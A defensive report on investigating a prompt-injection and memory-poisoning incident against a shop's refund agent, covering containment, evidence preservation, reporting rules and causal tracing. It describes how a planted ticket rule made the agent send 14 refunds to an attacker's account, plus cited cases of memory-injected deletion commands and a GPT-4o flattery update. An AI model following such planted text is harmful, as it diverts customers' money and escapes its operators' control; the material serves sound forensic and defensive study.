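*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a burst of refusals as a classic sign that someone is rewording an attack until it works.

The shop had no alert for several refunds going to one account. If the refunds were evenly spaced, an alert on the third would have fired at about 14:38, after a loss of $270. Customer complaints would have revealed the problem much later, because people expect a refund to take several days.

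Companies still need a way for people to report problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study covered production incidents in general, so the share for attacks on agents could be quite different.

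In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST advises organisations to set up a channel for outside reports and take those reports seriously. The shop's channel should lead to a person. If the only contact address goes to the support queue, the compromised agent will be the first to read a researcher's warning, including any attack text quoted in it.

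### Which refunds to stop

The employee could stop all refunds, block only account 5521, or block every destination except the customer's original card.

Stopping all refunds is the safest choice, but the shop issues a little over eight an hour, so a stop until 9:00 the next morning would delay about 130 customers. Blocking only account 5521 would delay no honest customers, but the attacker may have a second account. Allowing refunds only to the original card would have prevented all 14 bad refunds. If one honest refund in 50 goes to a new account, this restriction would delay about three customers overnight.

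The shop chooses the last option and switches it on at 17:14. The block has to be in the refund system because nobody knows yet whether the agent made the refunds or a thief used its key. Staff can still make ordinary refunds by hand while the agent is paused. If the bad refunds had gone to original cards for goods that weren't damaged, the block would not have stopped them, and the shop would have had to stop all refunds.

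The employee needs the authority to do this without calling a meeting. Meghnagi and colleagues say an AI incident has at least four owners: the security team, the team that runs the AI platform, the owner of the application, and the privacy or legal office. They recommend agreeing on responsibilities and rehearsing the steps before an incident happens.

### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

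With the refunds blocked, the shop can stop the agent in an order that preserves most of the evidence:

1. **Pause new tasks.** The harness stops taking tickets from the queue. About 20 tickets may be open, and each should finish its current tool call, log the result and wait. Killing these tasks would discard their working state and could leave it unclear whether a refund went through.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The shop replaces the agent's service key and revokes any tokens. It disables the agent's account but doesn't delete it, since deletion could remove the record of what the account was allowed to do.
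3. **Block outgoing traffic.** The agent's machines lose access to everything except the log store, which still has to receive the last records.
4. **Copy what is short-lived.** This includes the agent's memory, the contexts of the paused tasks and any temporary containers, the isolated environments in which an agent runs code. Pausing a container keeps its files and running programs, while a restart often replaces it with a clean one.
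5. **Export the provider's logs.** The shop downloads what it can and asks the model provider to preserve the rest.
6. **Freeze the versions.** The shop turns off automatic updates and saves the prompt, tool descriptions, policies and harness code. It can't copy a rented model, but it can record the exact version and ask how long the provider will keep it available.

If an agent is sending out customer data every few seconds, the company should cut its network access first, even if this interrupts tasks and loses some of their state.

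Sometimes it's enough to disable part of an agent. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to revoke an agent's access to a single connector within minutes, without redeploying the application. If the shop could switch off refunds, notes and outgoing emails separately, the agent could continue to draft replies for staff. But at 17:14 it would be too early to leave the agent running, because the harness might be compromised.

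The shop should compute a hash of each copy immediately after making it, then work from a duplicate. Nelson and colleagues advise recording investigators' actions as well as protecting the evidence. Investigators should use their own accounts so that nobody later mistakes their searches for the agent's.

### Which evidence disappears first

The times in this table are typical and vary between systems.

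| Evidence | What destroys it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Working state of an open task | The task ends or the harness compacts its history | Minutes |
| Files and programs in a temporary container | The platform deletes the container | Minutes to hours |
| Notes in memory | The agent overwrites them or an employee deletes them | At any time |
| Prompt and tool versions | The next update replaces them | Hours to days |
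| Model provider's copies of inputs and outputs | The provider's retention period ends | Often about 30 days |
| Access to the same model version | The developer retires it | Months |

The risk in the first row is smaller for a company that already stores full traces. Its memory store may be at greater risk, because an employee who finds the note containing the false refund rule will naturally want to delete it. Deleting it would keep the rule out of later tickets, but without a record like the one for T-481, it could also erase the only evidence of when the note appeared and where it came from. The shop should copy the note with its history and then mark the original inactive.

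The provider's retention period matters most when a company discovers an attack late. Meghnagi and colleagues give the example of a prompt injection that has been working for three weeks. If the provider deletes inputs after 30 days, the company has nine days left to save the first day's inputs.

### Why a restart may not end the incident

Restarting the agent clears its current context but not its memory. If the shop restarted it at 17:30 with the same notes, the harness would load N-88 into the next relevant ticket, and the agent would try to send another refund to account 5521.

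Deleting N-88 may not be enough either, because the agent could have repeated the rule in other notes. A search for "5521" would miss a note that said only to use "the new refund account". It is safest to restart the agent with an empty memory. Once investigators have traced the rule to 10:02 on day 1, they can read every note saved since then, which would be about 65 notes at 50 a day.

Queued retries and scheduled tasks can also continue the attack. Many harnesses retry failed calls, so a refund blocked at 17:20 might go through when someone lifts the block. An agent that can schedule tasks may have created one that runs overnight. The shop should copy these queues and schedules, then clear anything it can't explain. It should also ask its payment company to cancel any of the 14 refunds that haven't settled.

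If a thief has copied the agent's key, they can still use it after the shop stops the agent. The shop has to replace the key, revoke any refresh tokens and look for calls from addresses outside its own systems.

Other agents may also have the false rule. The delivery agent could have received it in a message from the support agent or loaded it from a shared memory. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking both the known target and other potential targets for signs of persistence, since the incident may otherwise continue indefinitely elsewhere.

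The shop can bring its agent back in stages. It would first give the agent a new key, an empty memory and permission only to read orders and draft replies. It would let the agent issue refunds again after the investigators have found the cause and tested the repair.

### How NIST's guidance fits, and where agents strain it

NIST Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues, replaced the 2012 version in April 2025. It divides incident response into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Within Respond, containment means preventing the incident from spreading, and eradication means removing whatever would let it continue. In the shop's incident, blocking outside accounts is containment, and taking N-88 out of use is part of eradication.

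The publication omits detailed procedures because they change too often and vary too much between organisations. Most of its general advice still applies to agents, but agents complicate it in several ways.

Recognising an incident is harder. NIST's definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority" and violations of security policy. The 14 refunds used a valid key and the proper tool, so an employee could easily file them as an accounting error. Meghnagi and colleagues note that when an attacker manipulates a chatbot, the network records an ordinary successful request. The shop should write its own criteria, such as treating any unexplained refund to an outside account as a possible security incident.

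Eradication is also less certain. NIST's examples include deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing vulnerabilities. The shop can delete a note and restrict what a tool can do, but it can't patch the model's tendency to follow such notes. Changing the prompt or the model may also alter unrelated behaviour, so Meghnagi and colleagues recommend rerunning a standard set of attacks and ordinary tasks after each repair.

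The same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, so Meghnagi and colleagues say investigators should rely mainly on reconstructing events from logs rather than rerunning the agent. They also warn that a commercial model may refuse to analyse attack text. They recommend keeping another model, such as one with openly available weights, ready in an isolated environment.

NIST recognises that a company may want to keep watching an attacker before stopping them, but warns that the delay can be dangerous and that the company should discuss it with its legal department first. At one $90 refund every 14 minutes, leaving refunds open would cost the shop about $390 an hour. The shop would probably learn little from waiting, because its traces already contain what the agent read and did.

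### Reporting duties in late 2026

The deadlines depend on a company's role and on the harm. These are some of the main rules in the European Union and California:

| Rule | Who reports, and what | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data, after a breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | May 2018 |
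| NIS2 Directive | Covered essential and important organisations, after a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report within a month | October 2024, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of software and connected devices, after a severe security incident or when attackers exploit a flaw | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | 11 September 2026 |
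| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, after a serious incident | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, after a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, after a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

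The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 formally starts on 2 August 2026, a date that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) didn't change. But the regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk to the same two dates as the logging duties, and without those rules the reporting duty has little practical effect. The law firm Pinsent Masons therefore lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. Systems already in use when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

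A serious incident under the AI Act involves a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers will usually report to a national authority, but most reports will go to the EU's AI Office if the same company developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in July 2026 that the European Commission had not yet published its final guidance on Article 73.

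Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. It can submit an incomplete report first and finish it later.

The shop probably doesn't have to report the incident under the AI Act, since the shop doesn't develop models and its refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk. It most urgently needs to find out whether the agent also disclosed customers' data. If the shop has customers in the EU and discovers on day 3 that the agent emailed one customer's address to another, it may have only 72 hours from that discovery to notify the data protection authority. Its investigators should check outgoing emails early, even though the alarm was about money. Every US state also has its own law on notifying people about data breaches.

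### What outsiders need from the shop

A regulator, insurer or outside researcher starts with much less information than the shop. Sidhu and colleagues propose a report template for them. The template covers what the system did, which model and version it used, how much autonomy it had, which tools it could reach, what safeguards were in place, and who the incident affected. The shop would report that 14 customers didn't receive their $90 refunds and that it still owes them the money.

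The template has one place to describe the system's behaviour without explaining its cause, and another for suspected causes. At 18:00 on day 2, the shop can state that its agent's key was used to send 14 refunds to an account that didn't belong to the customers, but it hasn't yet established that prompt injection was the cause.

Reporters also mark dates and amounts as known, estimated or unknown. The shop's first report would give 14:10 on day 2 as the estimated start and 17:10 as the known detection time. A follow-up under the same incident number could move the start back to 10:02 on day 1. The end date needs a definition, because the refunds stopped before the shop removed the note or repaid anyone. Sidhu and colleagues use the date when the system started working normally again.

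Outsiders also need records of the company's decisions, such as who approved a refund tool that accepted any account, and whether anyone had considered a rule for saving notes. Because the template covers every kind of AI, from facial recognition to chatbots, it has no specific fields for an agent's memory, prompt version or credentials, so the shop should add them.

The shop shouldn't attach all its traces, which contain customers' private messages. Sidhu and colleagues caution that attackers can sometimes identify people even in anonymised data. The shop could send the records for T-481 and the 14 refund tickets, with codes in place of names and account numbers, and keep the originals in case an authority needs to inspect them.

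## Reconstructing the sequence of events

To find out why the 14 refunds went to account 5521, the shop's investigators trace them back to the tool calls, and then trace the calls back to the text the model had read.

### The procedure

1. Establish the harmful event from a record outside the agent, such as a bank statement. The agent's own log may be wrong, or an attacker may have altered it.
2. Find the tool call that caused the event.
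3. List everything the model could read before it made that call. Leave out the call's own result, which often repeats the arguments.
4. Search those inputs for the value that did the harm, such as an account number.
5. If the value came from memory, find the task that saved it there and repeat steps 3 and 4 for that task. Stop when the value appears in something that came from outside.
6. Align the clocks of the systems involved and put the events in order.

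### From the bank statement to ticket T-481

The shop's bank statement lists 14 transfers of $90 to account 5521. It can't show whether an agent, an employee or a thief requested them. This is the trail for the first transfer:

| Record | What it contains | What to look up next |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | $90 to account 5521, with a reference number | The reference number |
| Refund system's log | Order 8114 and a trace identifier | The trace |
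| Refund call, day 2, 14:10 | Account 5521 as an argument | The call's inputs |
| Note N-88, one of those inputs | Account 5521 | The record of who saved the note |
| Memory-write record, day 1, 10:02:31 | The agent saved N-88 while handling T-481 | That task's inputs |
| Ticket T-481, one of those inputs | Account 5521, in text from customer C-2093 | Nothing earlier inside the shop |

All 14 transfers match refund calls in the agent's traces. Someone who stole the key and used it directly would have left entries in the refund system's log with no matching calls in the traces, so theft of the key is now an unlikely explanation, unless the thief also controlled the harness.

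Before the first call, the model had five inputs: the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, ticket T-530, order 8114 and note N-88. Only N-88 contains the account number, and the same is true of the inputs for the other 13 refunds. The task that saved N-88 on day 1 had four inputs, and only ticket T-481 contains the number. The investigators can't yet say who wrote T-481, because somebody may have stolen the customer's password.

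Investigators should also search forwards from note N-88. The agent made about 230 refunds in the 28 hours between saving the note and the first bad refund. If the harness didn't load the note for any of them, that explains the delay. If it loaded the note and the agent ignored it, something else must have changed at 14:10.

This trail depends on the harness recording which notes it loads. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) compared agents that fetch memories with a tool and agents whose software adds memories to the context automatically. In 289 successful attacks where the agent had to fetch the planted text, the log always contained a memory read before the harmful action. When the software supplied the text, attacks succeeded with no memory read among the tool calls. The shop's harness loads notes automatically, so a log of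 tool calls alone would not connect N-88 to the refunds.

A memory read before an action is also poor evidence of an attack. Leong found this pattern in 25% to 58% of harmless runs across 13 models, and withdrew an earlier recommendation to use it as part of a detector.

The trail shows the order of events and where the number came from. Proving that the note caused the refunds takes further tests. Finding the responsible code takes a separate search because traces don't record the program's individual function calls, as *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) points out.

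### Aligning the clocks

Investigators should match events by identifiers before they compare times. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built test cases from a large public collection of attack logs. The official attack timeline often differed from the logs by several seconds, so the team also matched events by details such as file names, process numbers and network addresses.

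The shop can match its refunds by reference number and then use the matched pairs to measure how far apart two clocks are. The refund system must receive each request after the harness sends it and before the harness gets the reply. Let S and E be the times of sending and reply on the harness's clock, and R the time of receipt on the refund system's clock. The difference d between the clocks (refund system minus harness) must then satisfy:

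R − E ≤ d ≤ R − S

Suppose the harness sent the first request at 14:10:20.0 and got the reply at 14:10:21.2, while the refund system logged the request at 14:10:16.4. The refund system's clock would then be between 3.6 and 4.8 seconds behind the harness's. If the second refund gives a range of 4.1 to 4.6 seconds, the investigators can use that narrower range, provided neither clock changed speed or was reset between the two refunds.

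Four seconds make little difference to events a day apart. They could matter if an employee changed the refund settings at about the time of the first bad refund and the investigators had to decide which came first. The investigators should keep the original times beside the corrected ones so others can check the correction.

### Copies and rewordings in memory

The first note an investigator finds with the account number may not be the original. Suppose that after the first bad refund, the agent had saved another note, N-131, recording that it had refunded order 8114 to account 5521. An investigator who started from the last refund could find N-131 first, trace it to ticket T-530 and blame a customer who had only complained about a broken grinder. Listing the inputs to T-530's task would correct the mistake, because they include N-88.

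Such copies were common in the memory-poisoning tests by Yang and colleagues. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks where a memory system retrieved planted text, depending on the system, it retrieved at least one entry that a later session had written or altered. The range rose to between 37% and 63% when the researchers tuned the text to the memory system.

Memory systems may also reword an instruction or keep only part of it, so Yang and colleagues used a language model to look for the instruction's meaning as well as its exact words.

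### The same investigation without the memory-write record

Now suppose the shop never logged memory writes, and its memory store keeps only the text of each note. The investigators can still trace the path from the bank statement to N-88, but no record connects the note to the task that saved it.

The investigators search the ticket system for 5521 and find it in T-481, in a sentence that closely matches the note. The agent did copy the rule from that ticket, but the surviving records don't prove it. They are also consistent with the agent having copied the rule from another ticket that someone later deleted, or with an intruder having written the note directly into the memory store.

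| Claim | With the write record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's calls sent 14 refunds to account 5521 | Supported | Supported |
| N-88 was the only input to those calls that contained the number | Supported | Supported |
| T-481 contained the number on day 1 | Supported | Supported, if the shop kept the ticket |
| The agent saved N-88 at 10:02 on day 1 | Supported | Unknown |
| T-481 was the only input with the number when the agent saved N-88 | Supported | Unknown |
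| The rule in N-88 came from T-481 | Supported | Plausible |

The shop can no longer tell how long the false rule was in memory, so it doesn't know how far back to look for other damage. It also can't be sure that the attack came through a ticket, so changing only how the agent handles tickets may leave the real route open.

Backups could narrow the possibilities. Yang and colleagues identified planted entries by comparing copies of the memory made before and after a session. If N-88 is missing from the shop's backup from the start of day 1 but present in the one from the end of the day, the note arrived that day. If T-481 is the only one of that day's 2,000 tickets to contain the number, it is by far the most likely source. The investigators still couldn't rule out an intruder who wrote to the store directly.

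### Correct guesses and supported findings

Language models often fill a gap like this with a guess. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on saved runs of the banking tasks in *AgentDojo*. The researchers had asked the agents to list, before each tool call, the inputs they were relying on, using labels such as "in-3". A separate table linked each label to a record, such as a tool result or the user's request.

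The researchers selected runs without regard to whether an attack had succeeded, and 64 proved usable. In each, they picked one action and one value from it, such as the account that received a transfer. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then read a packet of evidence and answered three questions:

- Does the value appear in the user's own request?
- Which earlier records contain it?
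- Which of those records did the agent cite?

The answer to the last question is a set of records, J:

J = H ∩ m(B)

H is the set of earlier records that contain the value, B is the set of labels the agent cited, and m is the table that maps labels to records. The symbol ∩ means the records that are in both sets. In 36 cases, a reader could answer without the table, for example because no earlier record contained the value. In the other 28, a reader without the table could justify only the answer that the evidence was insufficient.

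In one of those 28 cases, an agent read a bill, paid the account named in it and cited "in-3". Sonnet took "in-3" to mean the bill. The full record shows that this was right, but nothing in the packet linked the label to the bill, so Sonnet's answer was a correct guess. When the researchers added the table, Sonnet gave the same answer, now supported by evidence that anyone could check.

The results for all 28 cases were:

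| Reader | Table supplied? | Supported answers | Justified refusals to answer | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Sonnet correctly found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so poor reading does not explain its 26 unsupported claims. Of these claims, 22 were correct guesses and four were wrong, but an investigator with only the packet could not tell which were which. A test that scored only agreement with the full record would count the 22 correct guesses as successes.

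With the table, Sonnet's evidence justified its answer in 49 of the 64 cases, up from 26, but the number of answers that matched the full record rose only from 46 to 49. The table therefore mainly turned correct guesses into supported findings. For Luna, justified answers rose from 38 to 49, and answers that matched the full record rose from 43 to 49.

Asking a second model would not have solved the problem. Without the table, Sonnet and Luna made the same correct but unsupported claim in 11 cases. Neither had the missing link, so their agreement did not confirm the claim. Replacing the labels with random strings didn't reliably prevent guessing either. Luna's unsupported claims fell from 21 to 14, while Sonnet's stayed at 26.

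Even with the table, both models got 15 of the 64 cases wrong. An ordinary program that searched for the value and looked up the labels made no errors, and correctly declined to answer in the 28 cases where the table was missing. The shop should use a program like this wherever a question can be answered by matching text and identifiers.

The study covers only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and both models ran with reasoning turned off, so current models may guess less often. But no model can recover a link that its evidence doesn't contain. The table was removed deliberately, so the study can't show how often real companies lack one. Even a complete table shows only which inputs the agent cited, and other inputs may have influenced the agent.

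### Graphs of what an agent did

Following one number through the logs by hand is practical for 14 refunds. For larger incidents, investigators can store the records as a graph, with nodes for things and events, and edges for the relations between them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, proposed such a graph in May and called it Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's parts. It has the form:

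B = (A, V, E, α)

A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the edges and α the security details attached to them. Some nodes represent lasting parts of the system, such as models, tools and long-term memory. Others represent the inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions of a single run. The security details include a text's source and trust level, and whether a user confirmed an action.

In the shop's graph, one edge would run from the `save_note` call on day 1 to note N-88, and others would link N-88 to the context of each bad refund on day 2. An investigator would start at a suspicious node, follow edges backwards to its source and forwards to its effects, and check the security details along the path. Li and colleagues' rule for memory poisoning requires both an untrusted source and a later action that the stored text influenced.

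Li and colleagues tested the graph on OpenClaw, an agent system that can read files, run tools and save memories. In one of four attacks, a command to delete the workspace entered memory disguised as a maintenance rule, and the agent ran it in a later session. The graph connected the two sessions. These cases show that the method can work, but they do not report how often it fails or flags harmless runs.

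Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTracer* that some harmful calls contain no value to trace. For example, a web page tells an agent to register an attacker's access key and later clear its memory. The command to clear memory takes no arguments, so a search like the shop's could not link it to the page. AgentTracer instead uses the agent's written reasoning to connect calls that serve the same goal. It compares each call with what the user's request permits, then traces those outside that scope back to an external source.

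Yao and colleagues tested their method, AgentTracer, by hiding 100 attacks among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In 94% of cases, it found the exact log line where the hostile text entered, compared with 70% for OpenAI's Codex reading the logs directly and 43% for Agent-BOM. The comparison may favour AgentTracer, because its developers ran the test and had to rebuild some rival methods from published descriptions. AgentTracer also relies on the model's written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced it.

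AgentTracer normally examines the log only as far back as the latest user request. At the shop, it would trace the refund back to N-88 but not to T-481. Yao and colleagues suggest continuing from a stored note to the session that created it. In a small trial, this method found the entry point in more than 85% of 45 such attacks, though they consider the sample too small to generalize from.

These graphs can only be as complete as the logs. Li and colleagues warn that missing memory reads or writes leave gaps in the path. The graphs can also lack permissions. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that investigators can't reliably work out from traces or timing which delegated task an action belonged to. If the shop's support agent asks the delivery agent for help, the harness has to record the handover when it happens.

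A path in the graph also doesn't mean that the earlier item justified the later one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from information that merely influences an action. N-88 could lead the agent to send money to account 5521, but it isn't evidence that the shop uses that account. None of the benchmarks the paper catalogues tests the complete chain from source to outcome.

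### Language models as readers of attack logs

Anand and colleagues tested language models on conventional computer logs, which list events such as programs starting and files being opened. Their benchmark AuditBench, published in June 2026, has 51 scenarios, 15 of them harmless. The models had to decide whether an alert came from a real attack, and to find data theft, movement to other machines, and changes that would let an attacker return.

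The table combines results from the two halves of the benchmark. The numbers in brackets are false reports.

| Model | Real attacks recognised | Harmless log sections flagged as attacks | Data thefts found | Moves to other machines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 9% | 7 of 7 (3) | 2 of 24 (3) |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10 | 7% | 5 of 7 (4) | 5 of 24 (12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 81% | 7 of 7 (37) | 11 of 24 (45) |
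| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 80% | 7 of 7 (18) | 12 of 24 (41) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 | 14% | 3 of 7 (5) | 5 of 24 (19) |

Most models recognised every real attack, but the two Gemini models also flagged about four in five harmless sections. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised. In 18, the models' explanations relied heavily on suspicious-sounding names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs".

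Most false alarms came from only one or two models, so comparing several models could remove many of these alarms. This is consistent with the result from Yun and colleagues, because a second model can help when the first misreads the evidence, but not when both lack the same record.

Models also need records of what is normal for the company. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, examined published reports from an earlier AI investigation system. That system had mistaken routine monitoring programs for an attacker's reconnaissance, and in one dataset its final report placed only 3 of 16 known signs of attack in the correct stage. Zheng and colleagues found that records of normal activity contributed most to the quality of their own system's reports. The shop could give a model a few hundred ordinary refund traces to compare with the 14 bad ones.

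The models in AuditBench date from 2025, so current models probably make fewer errors than it reports. Smaller models often matched larger ones in AuditBench, but *SLS-Bench* (2026) found that larger commercial models and more reasoning generally gave better results. It tests newer models on summaries of 90 synthetic incidents. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on simulated break-ins to cloud computers. The models reliably found problems that an alert had flagged, but struggled to look for others and to repair the damage completely. T-481 never raised an alert, so a model given only the shop's alerts could easily stop investigating at the refunds.

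## Establishing the cause

The shop's investigators have traced account 5521 from the bank statement to note N-88, and from there to ticket T-481. This gives the order of events, but an earlier event doesn't always cause a later one. For example, the harness also loaded the shop's own instructions before every bad refund, and nobody thinks those instructions caused the money to go to account 5521.

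Calling the note a cause means that the refunds would have gone elsewhere without it. A log can't show this directly because it records only what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that investigators can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it by reading a finished transcript. They cite a study of 150 agent runs in which failures to check results were also frequent in successful runs. An investigator who read only the failed runs could easily have blamed the missing checks for the failures.

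### Three types of factor

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three types. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, system prompt and harness, and they stay the same from one task to the next. Contextual factors are specific to the case and include an unclear request, a tool with too much access or a hostile web page. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

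The shop's loss involves all three:

| Type | At the shop | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| System | The harness let the agent save a customer's claim as a note without any check | Require approval for notes about refunds |
| Contextual | T-481 contained a false rule, and the refund tool accepted any account | Remove the destination argument from the tool |
| Cognitive | The model treated a customer's statement as the shop's policy | Use a model that is better at telling sources apart |

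System factors can be hard to find, even for the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. If the shop had changed its prompt and its memory software in the same week, investigators would have to test the changes together as well as separately.

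### Ruling out other explanations

The investigators can test each rival explanation of the refunds by looking for a record that would contradict it.

| Explanation | Record that would rule it out | What the shop found |
|---|---|---|
| Injection through T-481 | Refund calls whose inputs did not include the false rule | N-88 was an input to all 14 calls, so this explanation survives |
| Stolen key | A matching call in the agent's traces for every refund | All 14 match, so a thief would have needed control of the harness |
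| Faulty rule written by staff | Histories of the prompt, settings and notes in which no employee's text names account 5521 | Only N-88 names it, and the agent wrote N-88 |
| Random model error | One input that supplied the same wrong number every time | N-88 did, and random slips would have produced different accounts |

Investigators need complete histories to test whether staff caused the incident. If the shop kept only the current version of its prompt, an employee could have added a bad rule on day 1 and deleted it on day 2, and the saved prompt would not show the rule.

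Ruling out a random error doesn't rule out a fault in the model, which still accepted a stranger's claim. Login records and the name on account 5521 would help show who wrote T-481.

### Finding the line of code with Origin

If the program itself has to be repaired, investigators need to find the compromise entry point, the function call through which malicious content first entered the application. Agent logs rarely show which line of code made that call, because they record functions such as "retrieve from knowledge base", each of which may involve many function calls in the code. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, November 2026) presents Origin, a tool that connects the functions in the log to lines of code.

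The paper's main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that researches a question and writes a report. A user complained that one report contained false information. Using the log, the analyst ruled out that the model had made the information up or that it came from manipulated web pages. The remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the knowledge base, but the log didn't show which call had loaded it.

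The analyst turned to static taint analysis, which examines source code to find where data from each function call could spread. It produced 1,895 candidate calls. The analyst then used the log to discard irrelevant code paths, which left 1,518. Checking these by hand would take hours, because a name like `loader.load()` doesn't show what the call loads.

Origin shortens the search in five steps:

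1. Developers label the functions that exchange data with outside sources, such as users and web pages, or internal ones, such as memory. In the five applications tested, between 2.4% and 8.9% of functions needed a label.
2. Origin traces where the data returned by each call could go.
3. It uses the labels and 12 rules to sort functions into regions. There is one region each for receiving input, planning and acting, recalling stored information, and assembling the prompt, and another for functions whose role is unknown.
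4. The analyst asks a question about regions. For GPT-Researcher, the question was whether stored information could reach the prompt and then affect an action. Origin returned 135 functions, and their names helped the analyst pick out the few that loaded documents or wrote files.
5. The analyst chooses a likely start and end, and asks for the paths between them. Origin returned four. One matched the incident, and it began at the call that loaded documents from the user's computer.

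If the application logged that call's arguments, the analyst can tell the user which file to remove. Otherwise, the developers at least know where to add a log entry.

Cai, Kim and Liu applied Origin to eight incidents in five applications. The analyst found every entry point, narrowing the candidates to one each time, and had to inspect 64% to 94% less of the data-flow graph. Three existing analysis tools failed in 23 of 24 attempts to confirm the entry points, even when the researchers supplied the correct answers.

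One of the incidents closely resembles the shop's. An attacker sent a chat message to Quivr, a conversational assistant, which stored it in memory and retrieved it in a later session with another user. The analyst traced each session separately, then linked the two traces at the database table that held the chat history. The entry point was the call that received the attacker's message.

These are good results, but they come from only eight incidents, which Cai, Kim and Liu chose themselves. They also excluded agents that choose their own steps at run time, such as OpenClaw. Investigators can't tell from those agents' source code alone which tool brought in the malicious text. Origin can still work if the text enters before the agent's loop starts and the harm occurs after the loop ends. In one attack, for example, the coding agent SWE-agent fetched a hostile bug report before its loop and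 applied the harmful code change afterwards.

The shop's agent chooses its own steps, and it saved the false rule inside its loop, so the shop couldn't rely on Origin. The shop has to depend on its traces, which identify the ticket but not the line of code that read it.

### Replaying the task

The most direct test of cause is to rerun the task without the suspected input. Because a model can respond differently to the same context, investigators have to run the task many times with and without the input and compare how often the behavior under investigation occurs.

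Suppose the shop restores the task from 14:10 on day 2, with the same context, order data and model version, but uses a simulated refund tool so that no money moves. The agent sends the refund to account 5521 in 41 of 50 unchanged runs (82%) and in none of 50 runs without note N-88. The true rate without the note could still be as high as about 6%, but this is far below the rate with it.

The result is less informative than it looks. No other input contained the account number, so an agent without the note could hardly have produced it. The test confirms that the agent needed N-88, but not what made the agent follow it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways of altering an agent's history, which the shop could use to find out:

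- **Correct an error.** Replace N-88 with the shop's real refund rule.
- **Change the apparent source.** Keep the wording, but present it as a customer's claim.
- **Substitute harmless text.** Use a note of the same length, to check whether a longer context matters by itself.
- **Add an error to a clean run.** Put N-88 into the context of an honest ticket from before the attack.

The apparent source of a claim can strongly affect whether a model corrects it. In one experiment, moving identical wrong claims between the model's own reasoning and other roles, such as user, tool or memory, raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points. If the shop's agent ignored the rule once it was marked as a customer's claim, labelling the source of every note would be a promising fix.

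Removing a note from one task measures only the note's effect on that task and misses any copies of the rule in other notes. To measure the full effect of T-481, the shop would have to restart from before 10:02 on day 1 and rerun everything that followed.

### Why a replay may differ from the original

A restored state can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a test environment whose tools failed at random. They restored each state five times and ran each copy forward with a fixed program in place of a model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20%.

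The saved states lacked the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every difference disappeared. The task's final result had been the same throughout, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much such differences would affect a real model. Even so, the shop should first replay the task without any edits and check that the replay matches the original record.

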